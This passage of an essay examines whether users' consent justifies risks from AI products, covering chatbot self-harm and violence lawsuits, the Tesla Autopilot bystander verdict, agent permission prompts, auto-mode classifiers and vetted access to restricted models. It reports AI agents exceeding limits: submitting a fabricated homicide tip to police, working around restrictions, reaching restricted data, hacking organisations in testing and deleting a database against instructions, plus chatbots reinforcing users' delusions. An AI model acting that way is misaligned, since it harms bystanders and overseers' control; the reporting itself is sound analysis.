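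The reminders may also achieve little, because people can know they are talking to software and still depend on it. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that he became deeply attached anyway.

Testing the model's behaviour directly seems more promising. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the earlier version. The company chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the scores do not represent everyday performance, and an outsider should check them. But they show that developers can measure this danger before release. If a developer does not test how its model responds to people in crisis, the risk is unknown but could have been measured, as with the lifespan of Titan's hull.

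### What protection costs

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The stricter bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and Newsom feared it would amount to a ban on teenagers' use. His concern is reasonable, since many young people appear to value these conversations. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About 93% of them found the advice helpful, though Cheng's experiments are a reason not to rely entirely on users' own ratings.

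There is better evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to wait. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among users with depression, significantly more than among the people who waited. Staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the result does not carry over to an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot, but it suggests that banning distressed people from chatbots would deprive some of them of help.

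Automatically ending a conversation has a similar drawback. It may stop the chatbot from making things worse, but it could also leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to in the middle of the night. A better default is probably for the chatbot to keep talking, refuse to give information about methods, and offer to connect the person with a human counsellor.

Alerting other people is riskier still. Suppose a system monitors a million users in a week, of whom 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's estimate implies. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will raise about 11,300 alerts, of which nearly 10,000 will be false. Sending police to those people's homes could do a lot of harm, while showing them a helpline number does little. People who fear a police visit may also stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring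 self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

Alerting parents can also put a teenager in danger. She may be asking about violence at home, or about her sexuality in a family that would punish her for it. Trained human reviewers can look for such dangers before contacting anyone, but they have to read some very private messages to do so.

Adults could avoid part of this conflict by deciding in advance. Some people with recurring mental illness already write psychiatric advance directives, which record the treatment they want if they lose capacity. A chatbot could let a woman with bipolar disorder choose, while she is well, to limit late-night conversations or have it contact her sister if she shows signs of mania. Her consent would then justify these interventions as well as her use of the chatbot. Advance consent would not help someone like Mathias Habib, whose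 family had no reason to expect a crisis.

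## Bystanders: people harmed by a product that someone else agreed to use

People harmed by someone else's use of an AI product are not asked to consent to its risks, so better warnings, age checks and tests of capacity could not produce their consent. By contrast, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib used ChatGPT themselves, so it makes sense to ask whether they validly agreed to its risks.

### A warned driver and two people at the roadside

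The most useful verdict so far concerns a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 km) an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Claims Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

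Before drivers first use Autopilot's steering, Tesla makes them agree to keep their hands on the wheel and stay responsible for the car. McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted, according to Fortune (2025). He had therefore accepted a warning about almost exactly the mistake he made, but the two people at the roadside had not agreed to anything.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee separately and took Tesla to trial. Tesla blamed the driver, a defense that had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first of these cases to involve a third-party victim. Tesla still had a respectable argument, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed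 control. But the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, and in August 2025 the jury held Tesla partly responsible.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. This table applies that split to the compensation it awarded, using figures from the law firm Hanson Bridgett:

| | Full award | McGee's share | Tesla's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
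| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total it owed to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. The amount Tesla must pay is still in dispute. Electrek (2026) reported Tesla's claim that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if it applies to Tesla's own share of the compensation, but would not reduce it if it applies to the full $129 million.

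The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla on appeal in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). They asked the court to cancel the award or cut the punitive part, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society.

### What McGee's agreement could and could not do

McGee's agreement with Tesla was good evidence against him because it showed that he knew the rule he was breaking. It probably helped Tesla too. In Florida, a defendant in a case like this generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so assigning two-thirds of the blame to McGee saved Tesla about $86 million. The victims could collect the rest only from McGee, and very few drivers have that much money. A warning that the user ignores can therefore reduce what a bystander collects, even if she never saw the warning.

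The agreement could not have waived the victims' claims, even if it had been as blunt as OceanGate's waiver, because a contract generally binds only the people who make it. Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorisation leads to the same conclusion, since McGee had no authority over Benavides Leon's safety.

Until the early 20th century, people injured by a defective product could usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. New York's highest court abandoned that rule for carelessly made cars in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). California's Supreme Court later extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car with an alleged defect veered into oncoming traffic. The California court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they cannot inspect the car or choose a maker with a good reputation, as buyers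 can. Florida's Supreme Court also extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

This is slightly more complicated for a popular AI product, because many bystanders will also have accounts. In 2024, Disney argued that a man suing over his wife's death after a meal at its Florida resort had to go to private arbitration, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. An AI company could make a similar argument against an injured bystander who uses its chatbot. But someone who opens an account to plan a holiday has not agreed to let other account holders endanger her. If courts accepted the argument, hundreds of millions of people would have given up their rights as bystanders without noticing.

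### The lawsuits over violence by ChatGPT users

McGee did not mean to hurt anyone, but in most of the bystander cases against OpenAI, a ChatGPT user allegedly harmed someone on purpose. That gives OpenAI a better defence than Tesla had. The allegations are still unproven, and the rulings so far have been about procedure and temporary protection.

**Suzanne Adams.** In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his delusion that his family was spying on him. The bank acting as executor for Adams sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court that December, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Both plaintiffs say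 that OpenAI should have designed the model not to encourage paranoid delusions and should have warned people of the danger.

OpenAI responded to the federal case on procedural grounds, arguing in March 2026 that it duplicated the state case and would waste the court's resources, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). On April 13, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other, and that OpenAI might have known about the risk of suicide but not the risk of violence to others, or the reverse. The state case belongs to the same coordinated proceeding as the suits by users' families, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

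The two cases concern the same conversations with the same model, but OpenAI can cite the "sole risk" clause only against Soelberg's estate, because Adams never agreed to it. Adams's executor therefore does not have to show that Soelberg was too ill to consent.

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to News From The States, she alleges negligence, gross negligence and defective design, and is also suing the accused gunman. Her lawyers say that ChatGPT should have flagged his conversations and that OpenAI should have warned the public about the product's risks. Reese Gourley, who was injured in the shooting, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

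An OpenAI spokesperson answered that ChatGPT gave factual replies that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's case. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. CyberScoop reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who thinks the Tesla award is too high, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting.

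**Tumbler Ridge.** OpenAI may find it harder to argue that it could not have known of the danger in the lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Victims and their families filed 30 new lawsuits around the start of September (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). They say the company could have prevented the attack. British Columbia's government has also sued, in federal court in California. It says OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

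The plaintiffs in the new suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for that decision, but OpenAI denies the claim (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). By September 18, the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

***Doe v. OpenAI.*** In April 2026, an anonymous woman went to court to prevent further harm, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. He allegedly used it to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). She said he had recently left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT against her again.

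OpenAI had already suspended the alleged stalker's account. Four days after the plaintiff sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until May 6, when he was due to consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order is about as close as a bystander can get to refusing consent. She can request one only if she knows who is threatening her and which product he is using. Nobody at Florida State or Tumbler Ridge knew this about their attacker.

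### What a company owes to strangers

Since the company cannot argue that these victims agreed to anything, it has to argue about duty and causation instead.

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from each other. Someone who overhears two people planning a burglary can usually go home without telling anyone. But a person whose own conduct creates a danger normally has to take reasonable care to keep it from hurting others, including strangers.

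The plaintiffs make both kinds of claim. The claim that OpenAI should have built a model that does not reinforce delusions is about the company's own product, much like the claim against Tesla. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police is about controlling another person, and courts usually require a special relationship before they impose that duty. OpenAI could therefore have no duty to report its users and still be liable for its model's design.

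Words can endanger bystanders, as a 1970 radio contest in Los Angeles showed. The station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest made reckless driving foreseeable, even though the station had never told anyone to drive dangerously. The court also rejected a free speech defence.

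But a California appeals court later rejected a claim against NBC by a girl whose attackers had allegedly imitated a scene from a television film, because the film did not incite anyone to violence. Joshi's case probably falls between the two. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT did not invite anyone to do anything dangerous, but unlike a film, it replies to one person about what that person has just written.

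A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a few of them will be violent without being able to foresee which ones, and so can a shop that sells kitchen knives. We do not hold the shop responsible for a stabbing, partly because a knife that cannot hurt anyone would be useless for cooking. But a chatbot that stops agreeing with a paranoid user would still be useful to everyone else. If OpenAI could have made that change at a reasonable cost, general knowledge of the danger may be enough for a design claim. Reporting somebody to the police, however, requires evidence about that person, which is why the alleged warnings from OpenAI's staff matter so much in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

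The plaintiffs also have to prove that the company's carelessness caused their harm, even though someone else committed a crime. Courts used to hold that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between a company's carelessness and the victim's harm. Most now make an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can't escape liability just because a burglar chose to enter.

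Even under that exception, the victims must show that the product made a difference. OpenAI's point about publicly available facts is a reasonable answer to Joshi, since the gunman might have found the same facts with a search engine. It is a weaker answer to Adams's executor, who complains about months of encouragement, which no search engine would have provided. OpenAI can reply that Soelberg was already ill. His own estate describes the delusional world that ChatGPT built as one he was "more than ready to believe". He may have become violent without ChatGPT, but encouragement can also do the most harm to someone in that state. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families would need to show that the police would have acted on a tip and stopped the attack.

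### The comparison with therapists

The best-known American rule about warning strangers comes from a killing at Berkeley. In 1969, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a young woman he knew. The psychologist had campus police detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned her. He killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

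Four years later, the same court limited the duty to warn. A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a child there within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the boy had not threatened any identifiable person. California's legislature then wrote a similar limit into the law for therapists.

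If courts treated a chatbot company like a therapist, this limit would exclude some of the current cases but not others. The man in *Doe* was fixated on a particular woman, and Soelberg on people he knew, including his mother, but the victims of a school shooting are often people the attacker has never named. A company can still tell the police about a threat to a whole school, so a rule for AI companies would not need to copy this limit from *Tarasoff*.

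A better reason to hesitate is that a chatbot company has the transcripts but has never met the user, whereas a therapist has met the patient, trained for years to assess danger, and may have only a few dozen other patients. Another is that violence is even rarer than suicidal planning. If one user in a million is planning a serious attack, that is 800 people among 800 million weekly users. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would find 720 of the 800, but it would also flag about 80,000 other people, such as novelists, angry teenagers and fans of crime fiction. Human reviewers could discard most of the false alarms, but with the same loss of privacy as in screening for suicide risk.

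Reporting could also backfire. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, leaving the public in more danger. The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. The study could not fully account for other differences between states, so the estimate is far from conclusive, but it is still a good reason not to assume that more reporting always makes strangers safer.

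These are mainly arguments against reporting based on an automated flag. They are much less persuasive if trained staff have read the messages and recommended calling the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say happened. OpenAI accepts some responsibility here. It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but that it might refer cases in which human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. This closely matches Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others.

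A user's consent can help a company protect bystanders, although it cannot make the danger acceptable to them. Therapists commonly tell new patients that they will break confidentiality if someone's life is in danger, and a chatbot company can tell its users the same thing when they sign up and again when a conversation turns violent. A user who continues after a clear notice has less reason to complain if the company reports a threat.

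### When people may put others at risk

A court that orders compensation does not settle whether it was right to expose the victim to the danger in the first place. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has written about this question for decades. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he objects to simply adding up everyone's expected gains and losses, because that sum can justify putting one person in serious danger so that other people can have something they want. (American launch rules avoid this by capping the risk to each individual as well as the total.)

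Hansson starts instead from each person's right not to have others expose them to risks to their health or property. He accepts that this right cannot be absolute, because almost everything people do puts somebody at a little risk. Driving is the standard example. About 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023, or about one in every 46,000 Americans. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to put them at risk, yet hardly anyone thinks that driving is therefore wrong.

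His solution is to judge driving as a whole practice rather than trip by trip. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers accept risk from one another in exchange for being allowed to drive. Someone who never drives can still benefit, because the system brings her groceries and lets an ambulance reach her. The fairness condition is needed because without it a community could give its poorest members most of the danger and a small share of the benefit, and justify this by saying that they were better off than before.

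Driving is a poor precedent for a company that wants to do without both consent and safety rules. Pedestrians do not consent to traffic, but driving tests, speed limits, compulsory insurance in nearly every state, and federal safety standards for cars protect them. American carmakers certify their own compliance with those standards, which is weaker than independent certification. These protections still go well beyond a warning to the driver, and pedestrians would have good reason to object to traffic without them.

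Tesla could use Hansson's view in its own defence. If Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused, it had made the roads safer for Benavides Leon before that evening, even though it then contributed to her death. That would be a good argument for allowing driver assistance, but not for leaving out a better way to keep drivers' attention, because a system with that safeguard might have given her the same benefit at less risk.

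The case for chatbots is similar but less certain. Most people probably gain something from other people's use of chatbots, for instance through better medicine or cheaper services. But the mother or former partner of a man with delusions may face far more danger than the average person, and an average benefit to the public does little to justify the risk to her.

A small risk per user is also a better excuse for users than for the company. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one killing a year for every 100 million people who use it. A person asking for a recipe puts others in practically no danger, and it would be absurd to require her to get her neighbours' consent. But a company with 800 million users should expect eight deaths a year. It can reasonably argue that this number is low compared with the benefits, but not that the risk is too small to be worth measuring.

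The legal scholar George Fletcher drew a similar line for compensation in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two drivers on the same road impose roughly equal risks on each other, so he thought it fair that a driver should pay for an accident only if he was at fault. The pilot of a light aircraft endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so Fletcher thought the pilot should pay if he crashes into a house, even if he flew carefully. By that test, Suzanne Adams was more like someone in the house than a driver. It's less obvious who corresponds to the pilot, because her son killed her and OpenAI supplied the product, and Fletcher's theory doesn't cover how to divide responsibility between them.

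Asking every bystander for consent would fail because, as Hansson explains in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), informed consent gives each person a veto. That works for surgery because a patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. If everyone a chatbot user might harm had a veto, one person could block the product for an entire city. People who share a risk therefore have to decide about it together, usually through legislators and regulators, and some of them will have to live with a decision they opposed.

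That kind of decision still requires the information an individual would want, including how often the product contributes to serious harm and how much it would cost to prevent that harm. OpenAI is now much better placed than the public to find out, because it holds the conversations. Lawsuits can make some of those conversations public, but only after someone has been hurt.

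## AI agents and restricted models: users who accept risks for other people

In the lawsuits over violence by ChatGPT users, the chatbot produced text and a person carried out the violence. An AI agent can also take actions, such as running code or using websites, so it can affect strangers directly. Its user may knowingly accept the danger, but some of it falls on people the user has never met.

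### How an agent asks for permission

Agent products can ask for consent with a warning at set-up, a prompt before each action, or an option to grant broad permission in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has used all three. When a user first opens it in a folder, it asks whether she trusts the files there. By default, it originally also asked before changing a file or running a command. Users who tired of these prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or switch off every prompt, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations.

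A prompt before each action ought to produce much better consent than terms of service. The user sees one specific action just before it happens, and she can refuse it without giving up the product. If she reads the prompt and understands it, she has authorised the action in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. (Someone who cannot program may not understand it at all.)

However, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that approving them can become a habit, but the rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them.

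Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands, with more worrying results. The developer site Hyrax reported that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so their attention faded.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, asking users to approve a whole plan may produce better consent than asking them to approve every step.

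Experienced users also seem to supervise the agent differently. According to a summary of another Anthropic study on the wiki jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, but the rate of interruptions also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise code, because a programmer can usually undo the changes, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

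In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's own test, it caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic benefits from a product that interrupts people less, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test, but the gap is very large.

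If the result holds up, auto mode makes the agent safer while weakening the user's consent. Someone who never changes the default has not approved any particular action, and may not realise that she has given general permission. She is probably still better off than when she had to approve each action.

### The user's own files and other people's

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing. He recovered the data, but if he had not, the loss would have been mainly his own. A well-informed user could accept that risk in return for faster work. Someone who gives an agent her credit card could likewise accept the risk that it books the wrong flight, because that loss would also be mainly hers.

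A user's computer may contain many files that belong to other people. A doctor's laptop may hold patients' records, and a freelance designer's may hold the only copy of a client's files. The designer can let an agent risk her own drafts, but she needs the client's agreement before letting it risk the client's files.

Some users already take more care when other people are involved. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all the code he writes but reviews the agent's work by hand when it affects other teams. Agent products could make this the default by asking for approval mainly when an action would affect someone else. These prompts would have to be rare, given how quickly the testers' attention faded.

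### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for information about the murder. The model filled it in as though it were a possible witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

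Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Broad advance permission often has this weakness because the person granting it has to foresee what the agent might do.

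The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", in a statement carried by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

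Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and several others. Claude also ran commands on outside servers, reached data that website owners had restricted, and submitted a form on another government site when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

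Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that seems fair for the false tip. But something other than the company's precautions kept the tip from detectives. If it had reached them, it could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A few thousand such tips could make the website useless to real witnesses.

Anthropic was both the maker and the user here, and it understands Claude and its risks better than any customer would, even after passing a very hard comprehension quiz. Anthropic's knowledge and willingness to run the process did not protect the police.

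These incidents happened in tests and internal work, so they don't show how often customers' agents affect outsiders. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the incidents it disclosed that July, in which its models hacked into three other organisations during testing (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). After the October review, the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Preventing a repeat of the Philadelphia incident required this kind of change to the testing, which no wording of a user's consent could have replaced.

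### Why a malicious user will sign anything

The users discussed so far have meant no harm. Someone planning to attack a hospital's computers will readily tick a box marked "I understand the risks", because other people will suffer them. He will also tick one promising not to break the law. His acknowledgement doesn't protect the hospital, though it might help a prosecutor later.

This matters more as models get better at finding weaknesses in software or helping with biological research, since attackers can use the same abilities as defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the two models that June, warned that without safeguards, Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". The company therefore released one underlying model in two forms. Fable was available to anyone, but passed questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model.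 Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An ordinary customer cannot get Mythos by accepting more risk, however well she understands it. Feinberg could support this restriction because it prevents harm to other people rather than to the customer herself.

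The safeguards also block some harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, since blocking medical researchers also does harm. But the people who might be hurt by blocking too much or too little had no say in it.

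### What vetting adds

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what security professionals must show before the company relaxes its cyber safeguards for them. It has three levels of access:

| Level | Work it permits | Evidence of competence | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking weaknesses | A description of the applicant's security work | No default limit |
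| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Professional certificates, accreditation, published work or similar | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

Anthropic's application process includes safeguards that a tick-box lacks. Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID, and companies provide registration details. This makes it harder to attack anonymously or to return under another name after losing access. Applicants must also state a purpose, which Anthropic can compare with their later use. Anthropic monitors use for abuse and can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

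Vetting can also require consent from someone who is at risk. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that a person with authority over those systems has approved each test in advance. If a hospital agrees to a test of its own network, its consent justifies the test far more than the tester's would. But the hospital's managers cannot accept a danger to patients just by signing a form, so they need to plan the test to keep equipment running.

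OpenAI has a similar scheme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber and now part of its Daybreak security products. Individual adults can apply for the lower level, Blue, while the higher level, Red, is for approved businesses. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and cannot resell their access. Since September 2026, individual members have had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved member's account.

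### What vetting leaves open

Vetting cannot reveal everything an applicant intends. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An approved employee may become angry with her employer, or an attacker may set up a plausible company. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications within two days, which helps people responding to an attack but leaves little time for investigation.

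Anthropic's public safeguards also have to work, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone who bypasses the safeguards could use some of the restricted abilities without applying for access. A rejected applicant might also turn to another company's model with weaker checks.

An honest, skilled user may still be unable to control the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose credentials few users could match, tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test was demanding and unusual, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, but the incident shows that the model needs to be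 checked even when the user has been.

American laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, which inspects the laboratories and screens people with access. AI companies mostly set and apply their own rules for vetting users. Anthropic involves the government in reviews for its Specialized level, and export controls once interrupted access to Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes. But a company that sells access has a commercial reason to approve applicants, and the strangers who might suffer from a bad decision cannot inspect its records.

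Being too strict also causes harm. An independent researcher can get only the lowest level of access from either company, even if she is better at finding dangerous weaknesses than a large firm's employees. If she misses one, an attacker may find it first.

### An illustrative calculation of harm to outsiders

The FAA's method for launches shows what consent does to the danger facing outsiders. Suppose 50 million people use an AI agent. All the probabilities below are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones:

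| Failure | Yearly chance per user | Outsiders seriously hurt each time | Expected number hurt each year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent makes a dangerous mistake | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50 |
| A user deliberately misuses it | 1 in 10 million | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | 70 |

Now suppose every user reads a perfect warning, understands it and gives valid consent. If they all go on using the agent as before, the expected total is still 70, because consent appears nowhere in the sum. Here is how it compares with other changes to the same example:

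| Change | Hurt by mistakes | Hurt by misuse | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every user consents | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A warning persuades a tenth of honest users to stop | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Vetting keeps out half of the malicious users | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A safety check stops 80% of dangerous mistakes | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A warning can reduce harm to other people if it changes what users do. A user who learns that her agent sometimes sends messages to the wrong person may stop giving it access to her email. A malicious user has no reason to change his behavior, so a warning does not protect his victims.

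If all 70 victims lived in the United States and the danger were spread evenly, each of about 340 million residents would face roughly a 1 in 5 million chance a year of becoming a casualty. That is lower than the 1 in 1 million chance the launch rules allow an individual from a single launch. But 70 expected casualties is 700,000 times the collective limit for a launch.

The maker could fairly object that a launch serves a few customers while its agent serves 50 million. The calculation alone cannot decide whether 70 injuries would be acceptable. Hansson's view of risk suggests that this would depend on what outsiders gain from the agent and what protecting them would require. But users' signatures do not entitle the maker to leave those injuries out of the calculation.

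Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one event that seriously hurts 100,000 people. This adds only ten to the expected total, and the accident record could show no sign of the risk for decades. A rule for agents would probably need a separate test for high-consequence events, like the one in the launch rules.

### When the loss is larger than the maker can pay

Some defenders of lighter regulation would rely on lawsuits to make companies careful. But individual victims face difficulties in court, and the approach works only if the company could pay for the harm.

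In another invented example, a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing outsiders $100 billion in losses, perhaps by crashing many businesses' computers at once. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The company can lose no more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. A safeguard that prevented the disaster for $500 million a year would be well worth buying for society, but not for the shareholders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

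Users' consent does not change that result, and users usually cannot cover the shortfall. OpenAI requires businesses in its cybersecurity programme to cover third-party claims if someone uses their approved access in breach of its terms, without the usual cap on what a customer owes. A large bank might honour that promise, but a testing firm with a dozen employees could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a damaged power grid.

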